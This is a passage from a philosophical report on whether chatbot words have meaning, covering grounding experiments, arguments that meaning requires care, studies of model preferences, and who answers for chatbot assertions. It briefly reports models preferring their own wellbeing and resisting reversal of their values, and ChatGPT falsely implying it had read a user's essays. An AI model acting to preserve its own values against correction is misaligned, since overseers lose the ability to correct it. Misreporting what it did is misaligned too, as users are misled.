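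They also raise the possibility that a model's states have content that doesn't match any human concept. A model learns from human text, but what it is rewarded for is very different from what matters to a person or a frog. The state that leads it to write "dog" might track a category that is useful for prediction and includes most dogs, a few wolves and certain cartoon characters. The differences Xu and colleagues found between models and people are compatible with this but don't establish it, because two people can know very different things about lemons and still both be thinking about lemons.

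If some of the content is alien in this way, that is a problem for the claim that an output gets its meaning from the states behind it. "The dog is asleep" would then be about the model's odd category, though a reader would take it to be about a dog. Stone and Stojnić could say that the reader is right, because the history of the word "dog" in English determines what it means, whatever the model's states represent. On their view, a model could write a true sentence about a dog while the state that produced it was about something English has no word for.

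## What do experiments on models show about grounding?

Several theories of meaning include claims about what happens inside a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires models to have states that track things in the world, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have anything like a speaker's implicit beliefs. Researchers can look for such states, and the clearest results come from artificial worlds small enough for the experimenter to know everything in them.

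### A board inside the network

The board game philosophers usually cite is Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue games written as lists of the squares played. The model's input included no board or rules, and nothing in it indicated that B4 is next to C4.

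After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on games with that opening was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal state. The best probe got 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. A probe of the same kind applied to an untrained model got 26.2 per cent wrong.

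A network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the researchers also intervened. In the middle of a game, they adjusted the model's internal state until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, leaving the list of moves unchanged. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed and illegal moves as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with an expected 2.59. Its predictions followed the board encoded in its internal state, even when that board conflicted with the moves in its input.

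Li and colleagues thought the model stored the board in a complicated form, because simple probes failed. According to Yuan and Søgaard's *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), a follow-up paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), got simple probes to work. They had struggled to tell black discs from white ones, but their error rate fell below 10 per cent when they had to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's. The model's categories were closer to "mine" and "yours" than to the colours a person would use to describe the board. This is a small example of the mismatch that Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect between the content of a model's states and human concepts.

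Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a simple mapping from one model's vectors to another's. Some matches reached 99 per cent, and they concluded that the models had all learned the layout of the board. But the models might resemble each other because they had all learned something else that helps to predict moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives some reason to think so. It tested how trained models generalised from a little new data. The Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, and two different boards can allow the same moves. The intervention is still good evidence that a model can represent individual discs and use them, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the whole board whenever it learns something new.

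### Which way is north?

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested models that had learned from ordinary text. Each model saw 20 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, labelled by the position of the 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner was "northeast". It then had to label a new grid. GPT-3, the largest model, was right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing among the eight directions. The smaller GPT-2 models did no better than guessing. In a harder version, where the examples covered only some directions, such as north and east, and the questions were about the others, GPT-3 was right 30 per cent of the time.

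GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, and the control experiment is more interesting. In case GPT-3 had memorised similar grids from the web, Patel and Pavlick rotated the labels, for instance by 90 degrees, so that "north" labelled a different side of the grid. GPT-3 scored 29 per cent on the harder version, about the same as before. When they assigned the labels at random, which destroyed the relations between the directions, it scored only 8 per cent.

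GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how the directions are related, for example that south is opposite north. These relations hold in the rotated world as well as the real one, so they don't determine which way north is. In this experiment, the examples provided that information.

### Three words and three villages

The rotated grids are an instance of the permutation problem. The same structure can fit many different things, or the same things in a different order, equally well. Suppose a model's vectors for "cold", "warm" and "hot" lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 2. They seem to match temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, because the gaps have the same proportions. But two other readings fit just as well:

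| What "cold", "warm" and "hot" stand for | Cold to warm | Warm to hot | Cold to hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Positions of the vectors: 0, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 20 and 30 degrees | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 30, 20 and 10 degrees | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Villages 10, 20 and 30 km along a road | 10 | 10 | 20 |

One of these readings swaps hot and cold, and the other turns all three words into names of villages. The distances give no reason to prefer the ordinary reading.

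Uneven gaps rule out swapping hot and cold. If the vectors are at 0, 2 and 3 and the temperatures are 10, 30 and 40 degrees, the gaps are 2 and 1 for the vectors and 20 and 10 for the temperatures. Swapping hot and cold would make the temperature gaps 10 and 20, which no longer fit. But villages at 10, 30 and 40 km would fit just as well as the temperatures. A richer structure can therefore settle which word goes with which temperature, assuming the words are about temperature, but it can't establish that they are.

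### Shared structure in text and images

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that networks trained separately on text, images and sound arrange things in similar patterns, and that recordings of brain activity show similar patterns too. Researchers typically measure how similar each pair of items on a list is in one system, do the same in another system and compare the results. If a text model puts "cat" near "dog" and far from "truck", they check whether an image model does the same with pictures.

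Ramidi and Scharp's review describes a blind matching test by Schnaus and colleagues. They took a model trained on images and a model trained on text and, without using any examples of correct pairs, searched for the pairing of pictures and words that best matched the distances between pictures in one model to the distances between words in the other. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to find the best fit with certainty, and in the most successful cases that pairing was entirely correct. A classifier based on the same idea correctly labelled 51.1 per cent of the pictures in a standard ten-category collection, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

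Roads and Love found that the correct pairing stands out more clearly as the number of concepts grows, as the example with uneven gaps would suggest. In another study in the review, a simulated learner started with some known pairs of words and images, then matched two new words with two new images by comparing their similarities to the known ones. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90 per cent with 83. This fits Harnad's idea that a small stock of grounded words can support many others, though here the experimenters supplied the stock.

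Some of the other evidence is much weaker. For example, when researchers compared word vectors with the brain activity of people listening to stories, the better of two models reached an average correlation of only 0.086. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the methods for producing vectors may create some of the similarity, and that all the data come from humans on Earth.

The blind matching test doesn't solve the village problem either. The experimenters chose ten words and ten picture categories that they knew belonged together. The search looked for the correct pairing, but it didn't test whether the words were about the things in the pictures at all.

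Huh and colleagues propose a more ambitious interpretation, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that networks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. Ramidi and Scharp reply that much of the shared structure isn't about anything real. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English, and the same is true of the equivalent words in Portuguese, but dragons don't exist. This is also a good reason to think that a word needs more than a place in a shared structure to refer to something.

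Ramidi and Scharp attribute the match to the way people produce text and images. For example, hikers see mountains and trails together, so they write about them and photograph them together, and both kinds of model learn the pattern. On this account, a representation is about the things that were involved, in the right way, in producing it. A model's representations of "hot" and "cold" are therefore about temperatures, even if the distances between three villages fit them equally well, because heat and cold shaped what people wrote with those words and the distances did not.

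This is a good reply to the permutation problem, but it relies mostly on history. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that grounding requires only the right patterns, caused in the right way. They only sketch what the right way is, and keyboards and thermometers also helped produce text about temperature. It is also unclear what the patterns add to reference once history has determined what the text is about, since Luke, the logic student, referred to Peano with a single false sentence. The patterns do help explain how a model can use "hot" sensibly in sentences that weren't in its training data.

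They also propose that if Bender and Koller's octopus had a camera, it could look for a mapping between its pictures and the castaways' words, and eventually produce an image of a coconut without having seen one. This might work if the camera recorded enough of what the castaways talked about, but footage of only the seabed would give the octopus much less to learn from.

### From a scene to a word

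The studies in that review mostly compare fully trained models. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed small models through training to find out how a model comes to link a word to its surroundings. They used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening, such as a child taking a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. At the start of training, "book" in a note was therefore no more related to "book" in speech than to "lamp", and the model had to learn any connection.

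In a typical test, a note describes a child asking for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the model expected the spoken word "book" to come next, and then replaced "book" in the note with another object, such as "toy". They did this for 100 nouns, with ten contexts for each noun and the other 99 nouns as replacements. Their measure is based on surprisal, which is −log P(word | context) and is high when the model finds a word improbable. The *grounding information gain* is the average of

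surprisal with the wrong object − surprisal with the right object.

For example, if the right object raises the probability of "book" from 0.02 to 0.2, the gain is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

The gain grew during training in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It hardly appeared in LSTMs, an older design that compresses its input into a running summary and can't look up earlier words. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models had just memorised which tokens tend to occur near each other. Early in training, the words with the largest gains were often those whose two tokens frequently appeared within the same 512 tokens of text. This relationship later weakened while the gain kept growing, which counts against the simplest kind of memorisation. But appearing within the same 512 tokens is a crude statistic,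 and the models may have relied on finer ones.

The researchers then looked for the components responsible. In a transformer with 12 layers, the object in the note had most influence on the spoken word in layers 7 to 9. They identified *aggregate heads*, attention heads that carry information from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. They counted a head as an aggregate head if at least 30 per cent of its measured influence followed this route. Late in training there were about seven on average. Disabling them raised the surprisal of the correct word from 4.77 to 5.62, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads gave 4.76. *Gather heads*, mostly in layers 3 and 4, collected information from earlier words into the token for the object. Disabling these did no harm, perhaps because the notes were so simple.

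This link connects text to text. If a transcriber wrote "book" by mistake, the model would learn to predict "book" just as strongly as if the transcriber had seen a book. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be viewed as a study of *symbol binding*, or how symbols become connected to one another. Coelho Mollo and Millière would call this relational grounding.

A second experiment replaced the notes with photographs. A network trained on images without captions turned each photograph into vectors, and an image generator painted over the object to create the mismatched scenes. The gain was smaller but followed a similar course. At the end of training, disabling the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96. Disabling random heads raised it to 8.11, so about a third of the increase would have come from losing any heads at all. Wu and colleagues also found heads with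 this pattern in LLaVA, a full-size model that takes in images, but didn't systematically test the effect of disabling them.

The photographs strengthen the case for grounding, because a real book helped cause the picture of it. But the model was trained only to predict what people said about the picture, and its predictions were never checked against the book itself. Wu and colleagues found a mechanism by which information about the current scene influences the model's choice of word. Anyone who thinks this information comes from a world the model can represent will see the mechanism as part of reference. Harnad can reply that the model still hasn't learned to do anything with a book.

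### What text leaves out

Two systems can arrange words in similar patterns but capture different features of the things the words name, so Xu and colleagues compared models with people one feature at a time. They used two large collections of ratings, one from 829 people. The ratings cover features such as how pleasant a word is, how much people experience the thing it names through smell or touch, and which parts of the body they use to interact with it. Text-only models did poorly on sensory features and even worse on movement features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual features.

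Harnad would expect text to leave out much of what people learn through their bodies. A more ordinary explanation is that people seldom write what every reader already knows, such as that they picked up a cup with their hand. Either way, the information is scarce in text, so it isn't surprising that pictures supply some of what is missing about how things look.

The ratings measure grounding only indirectly. A person rating how much she experiences lemons by taste can draw on having tasted them, while a text-only model can only estimate what people would answer. Training the model on people's ratings would probably improve its estimates, but better estimates wouldn't show that it had tasted a lemon. The comparison is therefore good evidence of how much of human experience a model can recover from text, but poor evidence of whether its word "lemon" refers to lemons.

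### A profile instead of a verdict

Quigley and Maynard propose a profile in place of a yes-or-no answer, and the results of such experiments could go into one. They define its measures using the intended meaning *i*(*e*) of an expression *e*, the meaning *m*(*e*) that a system in effect gives it, and the distance *d* between two meanings. The distance might be physical, if the expressions are about places, or a score for how far two answers differ.

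Researchers worked out a full profile for a simulated agent on a square ten units wide. "Red" names a landmark at (8, 8), and "north" means one unit up, or (0, 1), so "red north" is the point (8, 9). "Blue" names another landmark, and there are words for the other directions. The agent learned from rewards over 3,000 attempts, and the researchers kept two word combinations out of its training for testing.

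| Measure | What it records | The agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Whether the mechanisms are inside the system (weak) and the system also acquired them by learning or evolution (strong) | Strong |
| Preservation | *d*(*m*(*e*), *i*(*e*)) for single words | 0.231 for "red" |
| Correlational faithfulness | The same distance for whole expressions | 0.590 for "red north" |
| Etiological faithfulness | How much a mechanism that training favoured raises the probability of success | 0 |
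| Robustness | How far *m*(*e*) moves when noise disturbs the internal state | 0.176 for noise of size 0.5 |
| Compositionality | The distance between *m* of the whole and the combined *m* of its parts | 0.219 for "red north" |
| Systematicity | The share of new combinations the system gets right | 1 out of 2 |

Given "red", the agent goes to (7.941, 8.224), slightly off target. Given "north" alone, it produces (−0.097, 1.114). These add up to (7.844, 9.338), but given "red north" the agent goes to (7.726, 9.522). It has therefore learned "red" a little inaccurately and also adds a little inaccurately. It ends up 0.590 units from the right place, and Quigley and Maynard count anything beyond 0.5 as a failure.

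Etiological faithfulness corresponds to the condition that selection must have favoured a state because of its success. To measure it, Quigley and Maynard disabled the mechanism that reads the second word. The agent then no longer responded to "north" and went to the place it associates with "red", which is 0.778 units from the target. The agent failed both with and without the mechanism, so the mechanism's contribution to success was zero, even though it had moved the agent about 1.3 units north. Quigley and Maynard attribute this result to the pass-or-fail criterion and suggest measuring distance instead. If they had allowed errors of up to 0.6, the agent would have passed with the mechanism and failed without it, and the score for this command would have been 1, the maximum.

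A profile like this is useful to an engineer because it suggests training the agent more on "red", the word that also accounts for its failure on the new combination "red west". But the profile doesn't explain what makes "red" mean that landmark, because every distance in it presupposes an intended meaning that somebody has already specified. The simulation's designers specified it here, and Taddeo and Floridi would object to their doing so.

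Quigley and Maynard call text-only language models "fluent empty" at tasks in the world because the models have no history of success at them, even if they handle noise and new combinations of words well. Coelho Mollo and Millière would disagree about models whose fine-tuning rewarded true answers. More precise measurements of the same models wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which kinds of training count toward grounding.

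### Which theories gain from the results?

The Othello experiments support Coelho Mollo and Millière's view most. They had argued only tentatively that prediction could give a model's states content, and training on prediction did produce states that track discs and guide the choice of moves. This result is a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the model's states vary with what is on the board and affect its moves, so it seems to have implicit beliefs and intentions as they define them. They could reply that a list of moves isn't a language and that the model has no beliefs about what words mean, but they could no longer say that a network trained on prediction can't have implicit attitudes at all.

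Xu and colleagues' results support Harnad's view that the senses supply something that text lacks, but not his further claim that a text-only model's words are ungrounded. The experiment with photographs includes a learned connection from images to names, which is part of what Harnad asked for, but it involves no action. The permutation problem supports externalists such as Koch, because it shows why matching structure is not enough without history. The experiments otherwise have little bearing on the externalist view, because if a name refers through a chain of earlier uses, a model could do badly on all these tests and still refer to Peano.

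All of these philosophers can accept the measurements. Harnad and Koch, for example, can agree that networks develop structured internal states, that these states affect what the networks produce, and that text contains less about movement than about most other things. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot's word "lemon" refers to lemons, because Harnad requires a history of dealing with things, while Koch thinks a history of using the word is enough.

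## Must something matter to a system before its words can mean anything?

Harnad and Koch both use a word's past to explain what it refers to. Another tradition starts from whether anything matters to the one who uses the word. In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He thought a system to which nothing matters can't understand ordinary language, however good its grammar and general knowledge are.

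One of Haugeland's examples is about a friend whose white rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, which bolted so far up her trouser leg that she could have crushed it by moving. She had to take down her jeans in public, "very sheepishly", to get it out, and the people watching applauded. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University lecture notes on the essay, explains that Haugeland chose the story because German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting stupidity and others bashfulness. He thought that a translator could choose correctly only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident was, and that only a being with a sense of self can appreciate embarrassment.

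Language models now translate such stories well, so Haugeland's test no longer separates them from people. Lemelin (2025) concedes this in *Haugeland’s understanding*. Haugeland had described four ways in which understanding depends on a larger whole. First, a chess move makes sense only in relation to the rest of the game. Second, common sense tells a reader what was wet in "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Third, readers of a detective story have to keep several possible endings in mind. Fourth, some stories make sense only to someone who cares about who they are. Lemelin grants that current models appear to manage the first three. ChatGPT correctly explained that the raincoat was wet, and researchers who ran the leading test of this kind of common sense accept that models have beaten it.

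Lemelin still denies that models understand anything, because he thinks caring changes the ability itself rather than adding something to an ability that people share with machines. A biologist who studies cell division has to follow the standards of her field but also be ready to give them up if they stop working, even though her career and sense of who she is depend on them. He argues that only someone who can take responsibility in this way has a world of things, such as cells, to be right or wrong about.

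This defence protects Haugeland's claim from the translation test, but it also means that nothing a model writes could count against the claim. Support for the claim therefore has to come from the account of human understanding. That account makes it plausible that caring and understanding are inseparable in people, but it doesn't show that no other kind of system could have one without the other.

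### Heidegger, Dreyfus and the triage algorithm

Haugeland took the idea from Martin Heidegger, who used "care" for the basic structure of human existence. People find themselves in circumstances they didn't choose, are absorbed in what they are doing, and act with a view to what they might become. They also know that they will die, which gives their choices urgency. Hubert Dreyfus used Heidegger's ideas to criticize the rule-based AI of his day in a 1972 book whose last edition is titled *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). He argued that people see what is relevant because they are already involved in a situation, and that explicit rules could never capture this background.

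Neural networks pick out relevant context without explicit rules. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) accepts that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve, but argues that Dreyfus's deeper criticism still holds, because a network computes relevance from vectors and has nothing at stake in the result. Shakeri claims that a model cannot care about anything unless it can decay.

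Shakeri also claims that the absence of care is "genuinely explanatory" of failures that technical accounts struggle to capture. He gives three cases:

- A medical triage algorithm cuts costs by denying care to expensive patients.
- A policing model that maximises arrests concentrates officers in neighbourhoods that are already over-policed.
- A recommendation system spreads outrage because outrage gets clicks.

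An engineer would say the developers chose the wrong objective. Shakeri calls this true but incomplete, because the system also couldn't assess whether it should be optimising at all.

An explanation of a failure should identify something that distinguishes it from a success. Lack of care doesn't, because on Shakeri's account all software lacks care, including a triage program that ranks patients sensibly by medical need. A failing program differs from this one in its objective, and changing the objective would fix it. Care doesn't reliably prevent such failures either. Shakeri acknowledges that companies and bureaucracies, which are full of people who care, also pursue bad targets, but he says a manager can feel that something is wrong.

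That feeling could explain why people sometimes abandon a bad target. But a chatbot asked to design a triage rule can also object that cost is the wrong criterion. If Shakeri replies that the chatbot objects without feeling uneasy, his claim is about what the system feels and no longer predicts what it does. He comes close to accepting this when he says that he isn't offering a causal alternative to the statistical explanations. He is describing what kind of thing a model is, and the description may be right even if it explains none of the three failures.

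### What a bacterium has to lose

Heidegger was writing about people. Enactivists, who think of mind as something that living things do in dealing with their surroundings, find the beginnings of mattering in much simpler organisms. Hans Jonas set out the central idea in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), and Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A living thing has to keep itself going. A bacterium constantly rebuilds itself from what it takes in, and it falls apart if it stops.
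2. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, by a standard that no designer set.
3. It adjusts its behaviour to these conditions, for example by swimming towards sugar.
4. Its surroundings therefore have significance for it. Sugar is food for the bacterium, although nothing in the chemistry of sugar alone makes it food.

Di Paolo added step 3. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing to protect itself from a draught. Without step 3, the argument would imply that a draught matters to the flame.

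Step 2 is fairly plausible if "good for" has the ordinary sense in which health is good for someone. Survival can't be the whole standard, though, since Pacific salmon swim upriver to breed and then die. Enactivists can allow other standards as long as these come from the organism's way of life.

A conclusion about language needs two more steps:

5. Words can have meaning only if they come from a being whose surroundings have significance for it.
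6. A language model doesn't have to keep itself going, so its words have no meaning.

The factual part of step 6 is hard to dispute for an ordinary chatbot. Its weights stay the same whatever it writes, and a company pays for the electricity. If it tells someone that a death cap is edible, the mistake may kill the user but does not affect the model. Step 5 is the weak point, because the first four steps are about what things mean *to* an organism, not what a sentence means in English.

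### Machines with something to lose

If models lack stakes, engineers might try to build machines that have them. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. A chess program's goal of winning, for example, comes from its designers. Man and Damasio propose machines based on homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal states within survivable limits.

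Man and Damasio's proposal relies on soft robotics. Engineers have made electronic skin that detects damage in several places, and materials that repair themselves. A robot built with these materials could be hurt somewhat as a body can, and it could judge its actions by their effect on its own condition. Man and Damasio suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that it might then acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its behaviour akin to feeling.

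A system can regulate its own condition without having a stake in it. A phone dims its screen when the battery is low, but hardly anyone thinks a flat battery is bad *for* the phone. A robot with skin that tears would be more like an organism, because damage would threaten the thing that does the regulating. An enactivist could still object that the robot, unlike a bacterium, doesn't build itself. Even if sharp corners did matter to the robot, that would help explain what "corner" means to it, but it is much less clear how it would help explain what "Peano" means.

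*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) includes feelings in its mathematical definition of an organism. The definition has a set of symbols, a function *f* that assigns feelings to each symbol, and a function *n* that gives each symbol a number representing the organism's preferences. A symbol means something to the organism if the organism can ascribe feelings to it. The organism can do this even for new symbols, because each has something in common with the organism's past experience.

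Bennett concludes that current language models don't mean what people take them to mean, and he recommends simulating human feelings. But he also says that if we set aside conscious experience, reward functions could fill the role of feelings. Developers already train models with rewards, so on this reading his objection is that their rewards are too unlike human feelings, a difference of degree that further engineering could reduce.

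### Can an indifferent speaker refer?

Coelho Mollo and Millière would reject step 5 because they think a history of selection or reward supplies a standard by which a state can be wrong, even if the error isn't bad for the system. Ordinary speech also seems to count against it. A bored clerk who reads out a list of voters may not care about any of them, but the names still refer to them. Haugeland could answer that he requires only the capacity to care, which the clerk shows by caring about other things.

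A better test is someone who has largely lost that capacity. Shakeri reports a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever about patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, who deliberate endlessly because nothing matters to them. Shakeri takes this as evidence that care is important, but what these patients struggle with is making decisions. If one of them spends an hour comparing two restaurants, her words are still about the restaurants. This suggests that caring is more important for choosing than for referring, though the case isn't conclusive, because she learned to speak when things did matter to her.

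Having a stake would not be enough to give symbols meaning either. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who consciously and deliberately copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they stand for. Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious language model might not understand its own words. We can add a stake to his example. If a king will execute the copier for a single mistake, every stroke matters to him, but he still does not know what the inscription says.

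Krzanowski goes further and says that an outside interpreter imposes the meaning on the copy, but this doesn't follow. An Egyptologist who read a sign for "ox" as "duck" would have misread the copy, so its meaning doesn't depend on what she thinks. The conventions of written Egyptian are enough to make her wrong, even though the copier's experience and his fear of the king contribute nothing to the meaning.

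Haugeland's own claim, that only a being that cares about who it is can read, was about the reader. It is compatible with a model producing a correct German version of the story about the rat. The German sentences would have their usual meaning, and people would laugh at them, but the model would have no sense that the story is embarrassing. In this report's terms, it would miss the story's significance but not its conventional meaning.

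Someone who thinks words can mean something only to a system that cares about something could reply that there would be no conventional meaning if nobody cared about anything. People probably wouldn't have coined "sheepish" if embarrassment had never bothered them. That is plausible, but a language could depend on people caring about things without every sentence in it coming from someone who cares.

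### Do models have stable preferences?

People who say that nothing matters to a language model may mean that it has no preferences, that nothing is good or bad for it, or that it feels nothing. A chess program consistently ranks some moves above others, but losing isn't bad for it. Drought is bad for an oak, even though the oak doesn't choose between options and probably feels nothing. Evidence that a system has preferences is therefore not automatically evidence that anything is good or bad for it, and evidence of that is not automatically evidence that it feels anything.

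Most of the experiments are about preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which outcome they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent.

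They then checked whether each model's choices fitted a single scale. Their statistical model gives each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which represents how much the utility fluctuates. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

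Larger models' choices fitted such a scale better and contained fewer cycles, in which a model chooses *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility on their scale more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the scale predicts more than answers to forced choices.

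The best-known result is an "exchange rate" between lives. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving different numbers of people in each country, then calculated which numbers had equal utility across countries. For GPT-4o, saving about ten American lives had the same utility as saving one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from this study did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. This is a serious problem for the exchange rates, because a forced choice can turn a very slight leaning into a firm ranking. But the neutral answers are not necessarily more revealing, because people approve of a chatbot that values all lives equally, and fine-tuning may have taught the model to say that it does.

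Other studies confirm that a question's format affects models' answers. Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly what they preferred, the models chose one of these 48.2 to 100 per cent of the time. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term rewards. Reframing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but barely changed others'.

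Models are more consistent on some subjects. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models ranked films in much the same order on separate runs, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.93, where 1 is an identical order. The four large models also gave similar rankings when the researchers reworded the question. The title suggests that this consistency may come from critics, who have published a great deal about which films are good. A model can reproduce their ranking without having enjoyed a film.

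A model might also have more than one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this possibility, which would help explain why some other studies found cycles. If three orderings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are equally likely to guide a choice, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three, even though each ordering is consistent.

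Preferences can also come straight from the prompt. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a test with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The researchers told models that the two were worth the same but that people tend to prefer one, for instance choosing 26 Tanas over 28 Tenits. The models then chose between a safe amount, such as 5 Tanas, and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. Anyone who took the 5 Tanas because they liked the currency would give up half the expected value. Offering 5 Tenits instead helps to distinguish this preference from a dislike of risk. A model that favoured Tanas throughout would have a preference as measured by forced choices, even though it had only just learned of the currency and could never spend it.

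In Bennett's terms, these experiments measure something like *n*, the numbers that represent preferences, and leave open whether there is any *f*, the feelings that produce them in an organism. They also provide little evidence that anything is at stake for the models. The closest results are that GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and that larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. But a model can choose an option that mentions its wellbeing without having any. These choices could reflect the training text, which is full of people and fictional robots who want to survive and stay as they are. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist having their values changed.

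Unstable answers are equally poor evidence that nothing matters to a model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording. The average ratings differed by 17.7 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. People whose ratings change with the wording can still feel pain, and things plainly matter to them.

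## Who answers for what a chatbot says?

A listener may want someone to answer for a system's words, even if those words can have meaning without anything mattering to the system. People can say a sentence with its usual meaning without asserting it. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives the example of someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. The sentence is meaningful and true, but the speaker hasn't told anybody anything. If she says it in answer to a pupil's question, she has asserted it, and the pupil can complain if she is wrong. A chatbot's reply looks like the answer to the pupil, but it may be closer to the microphone test.

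### Assertions and promises as commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom thinks that asserting something means taking on a commitment. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) illustrate this with someone who claims that an object is made entirely of copper. She has to accept that it conducts electricity, and can't go on to say that it is aluminium. Other people can ask for her reasons, and she ought to withdraw the claim if she has none. They also keep track of how reliable her claims are. If she is careless, they can criticise her, stop consulting her or, in some professions, punish her for malpractice.

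The commitment extends to actions. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks in and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. Brandom thinks the child can't really mean it, because the child doesn't grasp what follows from it. He also describes a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, the squawk is good evidence that something red is nearby, but nobody can ask the parrot for reasons or hold it to the consequence that the thing isn't green.

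A promise commits the speaker to do something. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, emphasises that the speaker owes this to a particular person. If a man promises to mow his neighbour's lawn and forgets, the neighbour has a complaint against him that the rest of the street doesn't. Löhr thinks assertions work the same way, so that someone who tells a friend the bank is open on Sunday owes it to that friend to have a good reason for saying so.

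Chatbots readily produce statements that sound like commitments. When Amanda Guinzburg confronted ChatGPT about its responses to her essays, it replied, "I owe you a full, honest response here." According to Stone and Stojnić, its explanation then implied that it had read the essays she had posted on Medium, which was also false. If anyone owed Guinzburg an honest response, it could have been ChatGPT or the company that runs it. In other cases, a user who passes the words on might be responsible. Some philosophers think there is no speaker at all.

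### The chatbot

Williams and Bayne give several reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Fine-tuning can give a chatbot's outputs the function of informing people. We also distinguish between the things a chatbot does with words, and count an invented fact as a fault in an answer but not in a requested short story. And unlike a talking clock, a chatbot can defend, explain or withdraw a claim when a user objects.

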